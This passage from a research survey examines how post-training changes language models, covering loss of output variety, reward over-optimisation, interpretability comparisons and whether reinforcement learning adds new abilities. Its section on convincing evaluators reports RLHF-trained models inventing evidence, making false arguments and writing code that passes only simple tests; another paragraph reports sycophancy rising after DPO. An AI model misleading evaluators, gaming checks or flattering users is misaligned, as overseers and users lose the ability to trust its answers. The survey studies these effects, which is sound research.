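The Think version lost most of its variety before preference training, probably because its supervised examples came from only two other models. The Instruct version's examples came from a wider range of sources, so DPO had more variety left to remove. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their variety, but their answers were much less accurate.

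Losing variety isn't always bad, since some of what is lost is wrong answers. On GSM8K's school maths problems, the base model got 56% right with one attempt and the Think version got 93%. With 16 attempts, every version solved between 94% and 97%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-training improved reliability rather than capability. The comparison is useful for the dispute because every model had the same number of attempts. It supports the view that training elicits existing abilities in school maths, but scores this close to 100% leave little room to detect a new ability, and Olmo's base model had already practised worked reasoning during midtraining.

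Correct answers became more alike as well. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained when the researchers counted only correct answers, but on HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained. In story writing, the base model's 16 attempts amounted to about seven distinct stories, and the finished models' attempts to fewer than three. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time, though someone who wants 16 different ideas may still be better off with the base model.

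Post-training can therefore also take abilities away, if an ability is whatever a model can produce in a set number of attempts. An unusual story that the base model wrote once in 50 attempts might now appear once in 50,000. There is some sign of this in programming. On HumanEval, Think scored higher than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% to 98.2%), because its extra attempts mostly repeated the same solution. The loss may be reversible, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models start out more varied than the texts they should match, and that further supervised training moves a model's variety towards that of the texts, whether it starts too high or too low.

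### Convincing the evaluators

Human approval measures how good an answer looks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks in which people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then had people judge answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes per question, and the ten programming students who judged the programs had ten minutes.

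The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A trial had shown that people mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

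| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three experiments. In the first reading experiment, evaluators judged answers correctly less than half the time. When that model got a question wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted its answer 41% of the time before and 65% after. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and made consistent but false arguments. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but still failed the full set of tests.

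The ability to mislead evaluators may not be new. Pretraining data contains plenty of misleading arguments, and programs that handle simple cases but fail on hard ones are common too. A direct test would draw many answers from the model before RLHF, keep the ones the reward model scores highest, and show those to new evaluators. If they were equally misleading, RLHF would only have made an existing behaviour common. That seems the more likely result for these small models. Longer training could still teach a model to combine several misleading habits that the original model almost never combined, and the ability to deceive would then be new by the same standard that applies to mathematics.

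These findings also affect how to read earlier results. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers that should have relied only on the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors made those judgements, and the training had maximised contractors' approval. The improvement is probably real, because these answers are fairly easy to check against the text. But the judgements aren't independent of the training in the way that a test with known answers would be.

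Preference training can also make a model more agreeable even when no one deliberately rewards agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with the user after each stage of post-training. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the preference pairs built from a strong and a weak Qwen model produced more sycophancy than training only on the pairs that a GPT model had judged. Agreeing with users requires no new ability, so this is clearly a change in tendency.

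### Why RLHF runs are short

Training a language model against a reward model eventually makes its answers worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this reward over-optimisation as the point where raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how it happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements at every stage of many runs would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them. They then trained language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

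At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. The slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so the gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$. Measured against that peak, $a$ and $b$ drop out:

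$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = t\,(1-\log t), \qquad t = \frac{d}{d^*}$$

Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $t$ is roughly a run's length relative to the best possible length.

| Length of run, relative to the best | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
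| 1.4 | 2 | 92% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

Training for half the best length loses 15% of the gain, training for twice the best length loses 39%, and training for a little under three times the best length leaves the model no better than it started. Because overshooting loses more and the developer sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising throughout, it makes sense to stop early.

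Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Using a larger language model didn't delay the decline, since gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The KL penalty didn't improve the best gold score at a given divergence either. In these experiments, it worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings.

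The problem remains even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Even a proxy that matched human judgement perfectly would leave the gap that Wen and colleagues found between people's approval and correctness.

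Training InstructGPT's 1.3-billion-parameter model beyond 256,000 answers didn't help. Doubling the length of the run lowered its scores on two benchmarks from above GPT-3's to slightly below, even with pretraining text mixed in.

A model needs time to build a skill out of small improvements, so RLHF may have added few abilities to language models simply because developers had to stop it too early. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, by contrast, relied heavily on programs that check answers, with AI judges for open-ended chat. Ettinger and colleagues extended the Think model's run from 750 steps to 2,300. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Its chat score fell by five points, but most other scores held steady or improved. The developers stopped because they ran out of computing time.

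## What changes inside the network

Tests of behaviour can show that a model gives better answers after training, but not how the network produces them. Researchers have therefore compared networks before and after preference training to see whether it builds new mechanisms or redirects those formed in pretraining. They have mostly found that it redirects existing ones, but the clearest cases concern toxic language and refusals, where a model needs little new skill.

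### How researchers look inside

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer in turn adds to these numbers. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the input text. GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token.

Researchers use probes to test whether a model's activations carry a piece of information, such as whether a comment is toxic. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict that information from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is there, though the model may not use it.

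Researchers also treat the activations as a point in space and look for meaningful directions. The usual recipe subtracts one average from another:

$$t = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{true}}$ is the average activation on true statements and $\bar h_{\text{false}}$ is the average on false ones. If adding $t$ to the activations makes the model label false statements as true, then the direction $t$ affects the model's answers rather than just correlating with them.

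Weights are easier to compare. One can count how many changed, or calculate the cosine similarity between the old and new values, which is 1 if the two sets of values point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Bypassing toxic neurons

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They automatically generated 24,576 pairs of continuations, each with one ordinary and one toxic version, so no person ranked them. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extreme language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

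Part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds this to the activations $h$:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i\cdot h)$$

Each $i$ is a neuron. The weights $k_i$ determine which activations switch it on, $m_i$ is how strongly it is on, and $v_i$ is what it contributes. The fixed function $g$ is close to zero when its input is well below zero.

Some neurons had a $v_i$ that made insults and swear words more likely. DPO barely changed these vectors or any other weights in the model, with cosine similarities above 0.99 before and after training. But the toxic neurons activated less strongly, because tiny changes across the earlier layers had shifted the activations that reached them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

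Changes in a few toxic neurons explain only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the 256 most toxic neurons in four pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activation levels. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, but only 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. The rest came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons, nearly half of which moved towards toxicity.

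Yang and colleagues also matched or beat DPO's reduction in toxicity by adjusting the activations directly, without changing any weights, although the output then overlapped less with reference text from Wikipedia. This is strong evidence that DPO used what was already in these models. Because a model doesn't need a new skill to stop swearing, the result is much weaker evidence about mathematics or programming.

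### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small networks whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they trained networks to count how often a letter occurred in a string. They trained some of these networks almost entirely on the letter a, with very few examples of b, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly one more time than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

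When that shortcut always worked, the network relied on it. A probe could still recover the number of a's from its intermediate layers, and when the updates were small, the change was limited to about 5 to 15 neurons. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. If $f$ is the old ability, the fine-tuned network computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ can be as simple as adding one.

Researchers took language models that had learned to write simple stories and fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. Afterward, the models' activations still contained much of the information about twists.

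The exceptions matter for the dispute over new abilities because they show that fine-tuning can change the underlying computation when a wrapper isn't enough to solve the task. A network that had rarely been trained on b could learn to count it properly, but only if the shortcut sometimes failed and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was high enough.

RLHF could plausibly produce wrappers, because its updates are usually small and a reward model also offers shortcuts, such as answers that merely look convincing. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on very simple tasks, so they don't show how common wrappers are in a large model after RLHF.

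### Changing only the output layer

The last layer of a language model, a weight matrix $W$, turns the final activations $h$ into a score for every possible next token, $s = Wh$. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of the effect of post-training could be reproduced by changing this layer alone. They froze all the other layers of Llama 2's base model and trained a correction $\Delta W$, so that $(W+\Delta W)h$ gave probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama 2 Chat. The corrected model could choose different words, but for any given text it computed the same final activations as the base model.

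| Test (scores from 0 to 1) | 7B base | 7B, new output layer | 7B Chat | 13B base | 13B, new output layer | 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unsafe answers (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

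The new output layer reproduced the whole effect on safety and toxicity. On average, it reproduced 58% of the gain in mathematics and nearly 80% of the gain in truthfulness.

One problem asked for the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model added up the prices per dozen and answered $203. With the new output layer, the model multiplied each price by the number of dozens and got the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. Llama 2 Chat gave the correct total, $694.

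Changing the output layer can affect what the earlier layers compute, even if their weights stay the same. Each token the model generates becomes part of its input, so an opening such as "To find" can lead to a step-by-step solution, which those layers then process. The output layer also has many weights, 131 million in the 7B model.

The remaining gap in mathematics shows that the other layers matter, but not that they acquired a new ability. Repeated attempts at each problem would show whether the gap is only in reliability. Even if the gap persisted, human feedback might not be the cause, because Llama 2 Chat also went through supervised fine-tuning.

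### Facts, truth and refusal

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of models including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To find where a model handled a fact, they gave it a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They then replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from "The city of Paris is in France". If the model changed its answer to "true", that position carried the relevant information.

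The positions were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of 0.98 or higher for Llama. Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training kept the old representations of facts and developed new ones. These new representations are an internal addition, but they don't necessarily mean that the model knows more facts.

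Post-training also preserved the direction that represents truth. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on base Llama classified statements as true or false from the post-trained model's activations about as accurately as a probe trained on the post-trained model itself, with differences of less than four percentage points.

The refusal direction did not transfer in the same way. Adding the post-trained Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse all 100 harmless requests in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. Post-training therefore seems to have changed how the model represents refusal, even though base models sometimes refuse requests too.

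Some methods for comparing models can make old concepts look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary of concepts for two models. The standard crosscoder wrongly classified concepts as unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B when the base model also had them. A corrected crosscoder still found some concepts specific to the chat model.

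### An existing sense of success and failure

Reward may work through something the model learned in pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several language models in a maze whose symbols had no obvious good or bad associations. They extracted one direction from the activations on rewarded paths and another from the activations on punished paths, and the two were nearly opposite.

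These directions also affected tasks unrelated to mazes. Adding the punishment direction made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more, express more uncertainty and backtrack excessively. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Because these effects also appeared in models never trained on the maze, Han and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning uses an existing "functional welfare axis", a representation of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

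This is good evidence that the axis came from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the skill of solving the maze did, since a model could learn a new skill using a representation of success it already had. The effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so they aren't specific to training by reward.

### Possible new abilities

The best candidate for an ability that preference training adds comes from research on introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds a concept's direction to a model's activations and tests whether the model detects an injected thought. The score is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, so guessing scores zero.

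After DPO on 5,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the supervised version of Olmo 3.1 32B scored 14.4 percentage points. With a higher $\beta$ of 0.5, its score stayed at chance. Similar training raised the base version of Gemma 3 27B from −2.7 to 4.6 points at best, while Google's post-trained version scored 38.2.

The base models may have had some of this ability without reporting it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in such tests and that less reluctant versions did better. A probe couldn't show whether the base models had the ability, because it could find the injected concept in any model, even one that couldn't report it. A better test would be to give the base models worked examples of the task and check whether they score above chance.

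*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and a classifier taken from a reasoning model controls when the direction for each kind of reasoning step is added to the base model's activations. The hybrid recovered much of the reasoning model's advantage in some cases, but the share it recovered differed greatly between models trained by reinforcement learning and models trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

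*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) instead argues that reasoning training reorganises how activations develop over a whole solution. In models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, transferring those patterns to the base model improved its performance on difficult problems. The two accounts may be compatible, because learning when to use each step could make long solutions achievable in practice.

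### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared the weights of published models before and after training. They counted differences of up to 0.00001 as no change.

| Training | Share of weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| Reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
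| Supervised fine-tuning, several models | 6–15% |

The changed weights were spread across nearly all the layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the training runs and let only those weights change, they got almost exactly the same models, but they needed the original runs to find out which weights to use. The weights changed in runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% by chance.

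Further tests suggest that the sparsity of weight changes depends mainly on the training data, not on whether the method is reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, whereas DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a reinforcement learning run made almost no difference. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore attribute sparse changes mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. This fits the view that a single update selects among existing behaviors, but many such updates could still produce new ones.

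Rounding also hides many changes. Models commonly compute with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its rounded value changes. A typical update in their experiments was about 0.000003, so a weight of 0.02 would need about 26 updates in the same direction to change its rounded value.

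Miahi and Belilovsky found that training produced adjustments for about 99% of the weights at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. The training system kept the small adjustments in a more precise copy of the weights, where they could accumulate. They also cite a finding that this sparsity in the rounded weights' changes disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

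Rounding may not be the whole explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates a real tendency of RLVR to avoid the principal weights, which contribute most to the main patterns in the pretrained weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that RLVR changes more weights as training continues, and that supervised models move in shared directions while different RLVR models don't. Two RLVR runs can therefore change many of the same weights but adjust them differently.

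### Why the size of a change doesn't show what was learned

The 4.8% of weights that changed in Tülu 3 70B is still about 3.4 billion, more than SmolLM3 has in total.

Tiny changes can also add up. Suppose a token's score depends on 4,096 activations, each either +1 or −1, through weights of size 0.02. Training raises a weight by 0.001 where the activation is +1 and lowers it by 0.001 where the activation is −1. The score then changes by

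$$\Delta s = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} \Delta w_i h_i = 4096 \times 0.001 \approx 4.1$$

This multiplies the token's odds by about $e^{4.1}$, or 60. Yet each weight has changed by only 5%, and the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is above 0.99.

A small change to a network's weights can make a token more likely without adding an ability, but it can also connect abilities the network already has. For example, a network might be able to multiply single digits and to add, but never pass the products to the part that adds. Changing a few weights could make that connection and let the network multiply long numbers, which it might not have managed before in a million attempts. That ability would be new if the test is success within a fixed number of attempts, but the change could still count as superficial under task complexity, which measures how much information someone has to add to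 the model.

In this example, training would leave the part that multiplies and the part that adds unchanged. Finding them afterwards would show that training hadn't erased them, but it wouldn't rule out a new connection between them. Similarly, the survival of the toxic neurons in GPT-2 shows that the model kept the means to produce toxic text, but it doesn't show that DPO taught the model nothing new.

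A large change in the weights doesn't prove that a model learned something new. If someone shuffled the neurons within every MLP and moved their connections with them, most of the MLP weights would have different values, but the network would compute the same function.

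## Whether training on checkable answers goes beyond the base model

RLHF is a poor test of whether reward can build new abilities, because developers have to stop training before the model learns to exploit the reward model. RLVR mostly avoids this problem. A program that checks answers against known solutions is as reliable late in training as at the start, and it can grade work that few human raters could follow. Developers can therefore train for longer and on harder problems, and researchers can count correct answers without relying on human judgment. If reward can take a language model beyond its base, the evidence should appear in RLVR.

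### When the base model gets enough attempts

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba. They tested each model on six sets of problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

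The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those and four others.

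Yue and colleagues also argued that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity on 16 answers from the trained model. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a model finds the average token in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)^{-1/T}$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. The perplexity was low, as it is for text the base model tends to write itself. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a few very unlikely ones. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer become a thousand times less likely, the perplexity rises by only 7%, while the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. Even such a low probability doesn't prove that the base model couldn't find the solution, since it might reach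 it with different wording. But because perplexity can miss so large a drop, the lists of solved problems are better evidence.

Yue and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining both helps and limits the search for answers. There are too many possible texts to explore without guidance, so the model needs what it learned in pretraining to find any rewarded answer. Attempts that depart from this are mostly nonsense and get no reward, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does. They limit the conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration, longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might change it. They also found that a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did much better than its base model however many attempts both were given.

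### Counting only sound reasoning

Some of this late lead for base models could come from lucky answers. To test this, Wen and colleagues applied their stricter count, which also requires sound reasoning, to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. When they counted correct answers alone, they got the same result as Yue and colleagues. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model led at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because its problems came out after the base model's training data ended. On two easier sets, the base model could already solve the problems within a few tries, and on Minerva, which includes a lot of physics, training brought no improvement.

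They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $a$ the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and $b$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. With large groups of attempts, the average advantages under GRPO are

$$\bar A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

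where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose $p$ is 0.1, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.2. The average reward is then 0.27 and $\sigma$ is 0.44, so sound attempts get an average advantage of 1.42 and flawed ones −0.16. Training makes sound reasoning more common even though the checker never looks at it.

This explains well why RLVR improves reasoning, but it fits the selection view just as well as the opposing one, because training has no sound attempts to reward if $p$ is zero. In their own training run, Wen and colleagues found that the stricter score improved within 20 steps, which is more like bringing out an existing habit than building a new skill.

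The judge is also a weak point. It was an 8-billion-parameter model that accepted reasoning only if it was both complete and accurate, so a terse solution that skipped steps could fail. Yue and colleagues checked rare successes on AIME 2024 by hand and found sound reasoning for four of six problems from the trained model and five of six from its base. Programming tests avoid the problem of lucky answers, but the evidence from them is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), whose trained model kept its lead over its base on recent programming problems.

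### How long the training lasts

Yue and colleagues also followed a single run as it went on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
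| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The longer the model trained, the fewer problems it could solve at all, but it was training on the same 2,000 problems repeatedly. At 128 prompts per step, it had gone through them about 29 times by step 450. Between steps 150 and 450, its one-attempt score rose by 16 points on those problems and by only 3 on new ones. The run shows the effect of training on a small set for too long, and provides little evidence about the effect of thousands of steps on fresh problems.

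*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It periodically reset the reference model, so that the KL penalty measured the distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. As Wen and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that earlier runs covered a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. *ProRL* reported new patterns of reasoning and a wider range of solvable problems, although Wen and colleagues note that it also acknowledged losses on pass@k.

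The resets can't add abilities by themselves. If every stage reached the ideal solution of its objective, $n$ stages would give

$$q_n(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{nR(y)/\beta}$$

which is the same as one stage with a penalty $n$ times weaker. If *ProRL* is right, the new abilities must come from the answers that the model generates along the way, which a formula for a fixed starting model leaves out.

Shorter runs mostly give the opposite result. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a self-published book (Verma, 2026), compares Qwen3-14B with a version trained for 200 steps. Both models had up to 64 attempts at each of 30 mathematics problems. The trained model scored 2.1 points higher with one attempt. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Verma concluded that RLVR "sharpens and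 does not expand", and so cancelled a planned longer run.

Thirty problems are too few to support that conclusion strongly. If training brought one in ten unsolved problems within reach, a test with ten unsolved problems would still show no gain 35% of the time. The cancelled run was the one that could have tested *ProRL*'s claim, and Verma says the effect of much longer training remains an open question. Progress can also come late. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learning to write simulation programs suddenly began to pass far more of its training tasks near step 200 of 300.

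A training run can also seem to reach its limit for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 600 steps. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 17.5%, but the share correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so the model had mostly learned to format its answers. Progress then stalled because the training schedule kept shrinking the updates. When the researchers restarted with a constant update size and trained for 2,000 more steps, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

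They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. But they didn't check whether the original model could have solved the same problems with more attempts, so the training may only have made the model more reliable.

### How hard the problems are

Du and colleagues did make that check on another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 school mathematics problems from GSM8K that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29.

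This is clear evidence of elicitation, but the problems were easy for the base model, which already solved 23.5% of them with a single sampled attempt and 60% within four. Such a test can find new abilities only among problems that the base model almost never solves. The same limitation applies to MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, where Yue and colleagues' base model solved 96.2% within 256 attempts.

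Another of Du and colleagues' tests shows how much difficulty matters. They gave the base model worked examples in its prompt and compared the result with reinforcement learning:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, examples in the prompt produced 97% of the gain that training did, but on the harder set they produced only 36%. The rest of the gain isn't necessarily a new ability, since the base model might have closed the gap with more attempts. Someone who tested only GSM8K would conclude that training did almost nothing a prompt couldn't.

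### Which decisions change

To find the source of the gain on harder problems, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Its one-attempt score rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, and the combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

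The base model did less well when it used its own first choices at the points of disagreement, scoring 14.7% after the same opening word. Copying the trained model's habits didn't reproduce the gain either. Starting every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised the score to 13.2%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's pauses to check itself, lowered it to 4.5%. The trained model seems to pause when a check is useful, which the fixed rule doesn't do.

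In the 38 successful answers that the researchers examined, the base model borrowed about 240 tokens per answer, which is more than the phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle might suggest. Three-quarters of the changes were ordinary wording, and it isn't clear how many of the 240 mattered.

Zhang and colleagues also gave each model many more attempts. These are the percentages of the 120 problems solved:

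| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The first two columns repeat Yue and colleagues' finding, with the two models level at 256 attempts. The third column complicates their conclusion. The combination beat the trained model by 6 points, apparently because it kept more of the base model's variety while making better choices. The trained model's score can therefore understate how useful its decisions are. The combination's lead over the base model is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The combination also has to run both models at every token. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show that training created solutions the base model couldn't reach.

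### Combining known skills

Artificial tasks provide the best evidence for new abilities, because with ordinary mathematics tests nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the base model saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model basic functions on strings and then used reinforcement learning to train it to combine them. For example, if $g$ moves every letter one place along the alphabet and $f$ moves the first letter to the end, then $g$ turns "abc" into "bcd" and $f(g(\text{abc}))$ is "cdb". *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses these functions. It gives the model their names but not their definitions, and rewards only an exactly correct final string.

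Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models acquired new skills by combining old ones. The ability to combine skills also transferred to a different task where the models had never practised doing so, provided they already knew that task's basic skills. The researchers report that training on the same data by ordinary next-token prediction produced neither result, so the data alone can't explain the gain.

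*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* comes closest to answering an objection that defenders of the selection view could raise, that a model that knows $f$ and $g$ must already be able to apply one after the other, at least sometimes. The researchers trained a model from scratch on known chains of symbol-rewriting steps, so they could check everything it had learned. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Supervised training on the model's own successes helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. By the standard of success within a stated number of attempts, reinforcement learning gave the model a new ability, though in a much simpler setting than mathematics.

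In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found something similar with Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Training on some problems also helped models solve problems with more numbers and problems that required expressions of unfamiliar shape. The models learned expressions that split the work evenly between their parts before they learned lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

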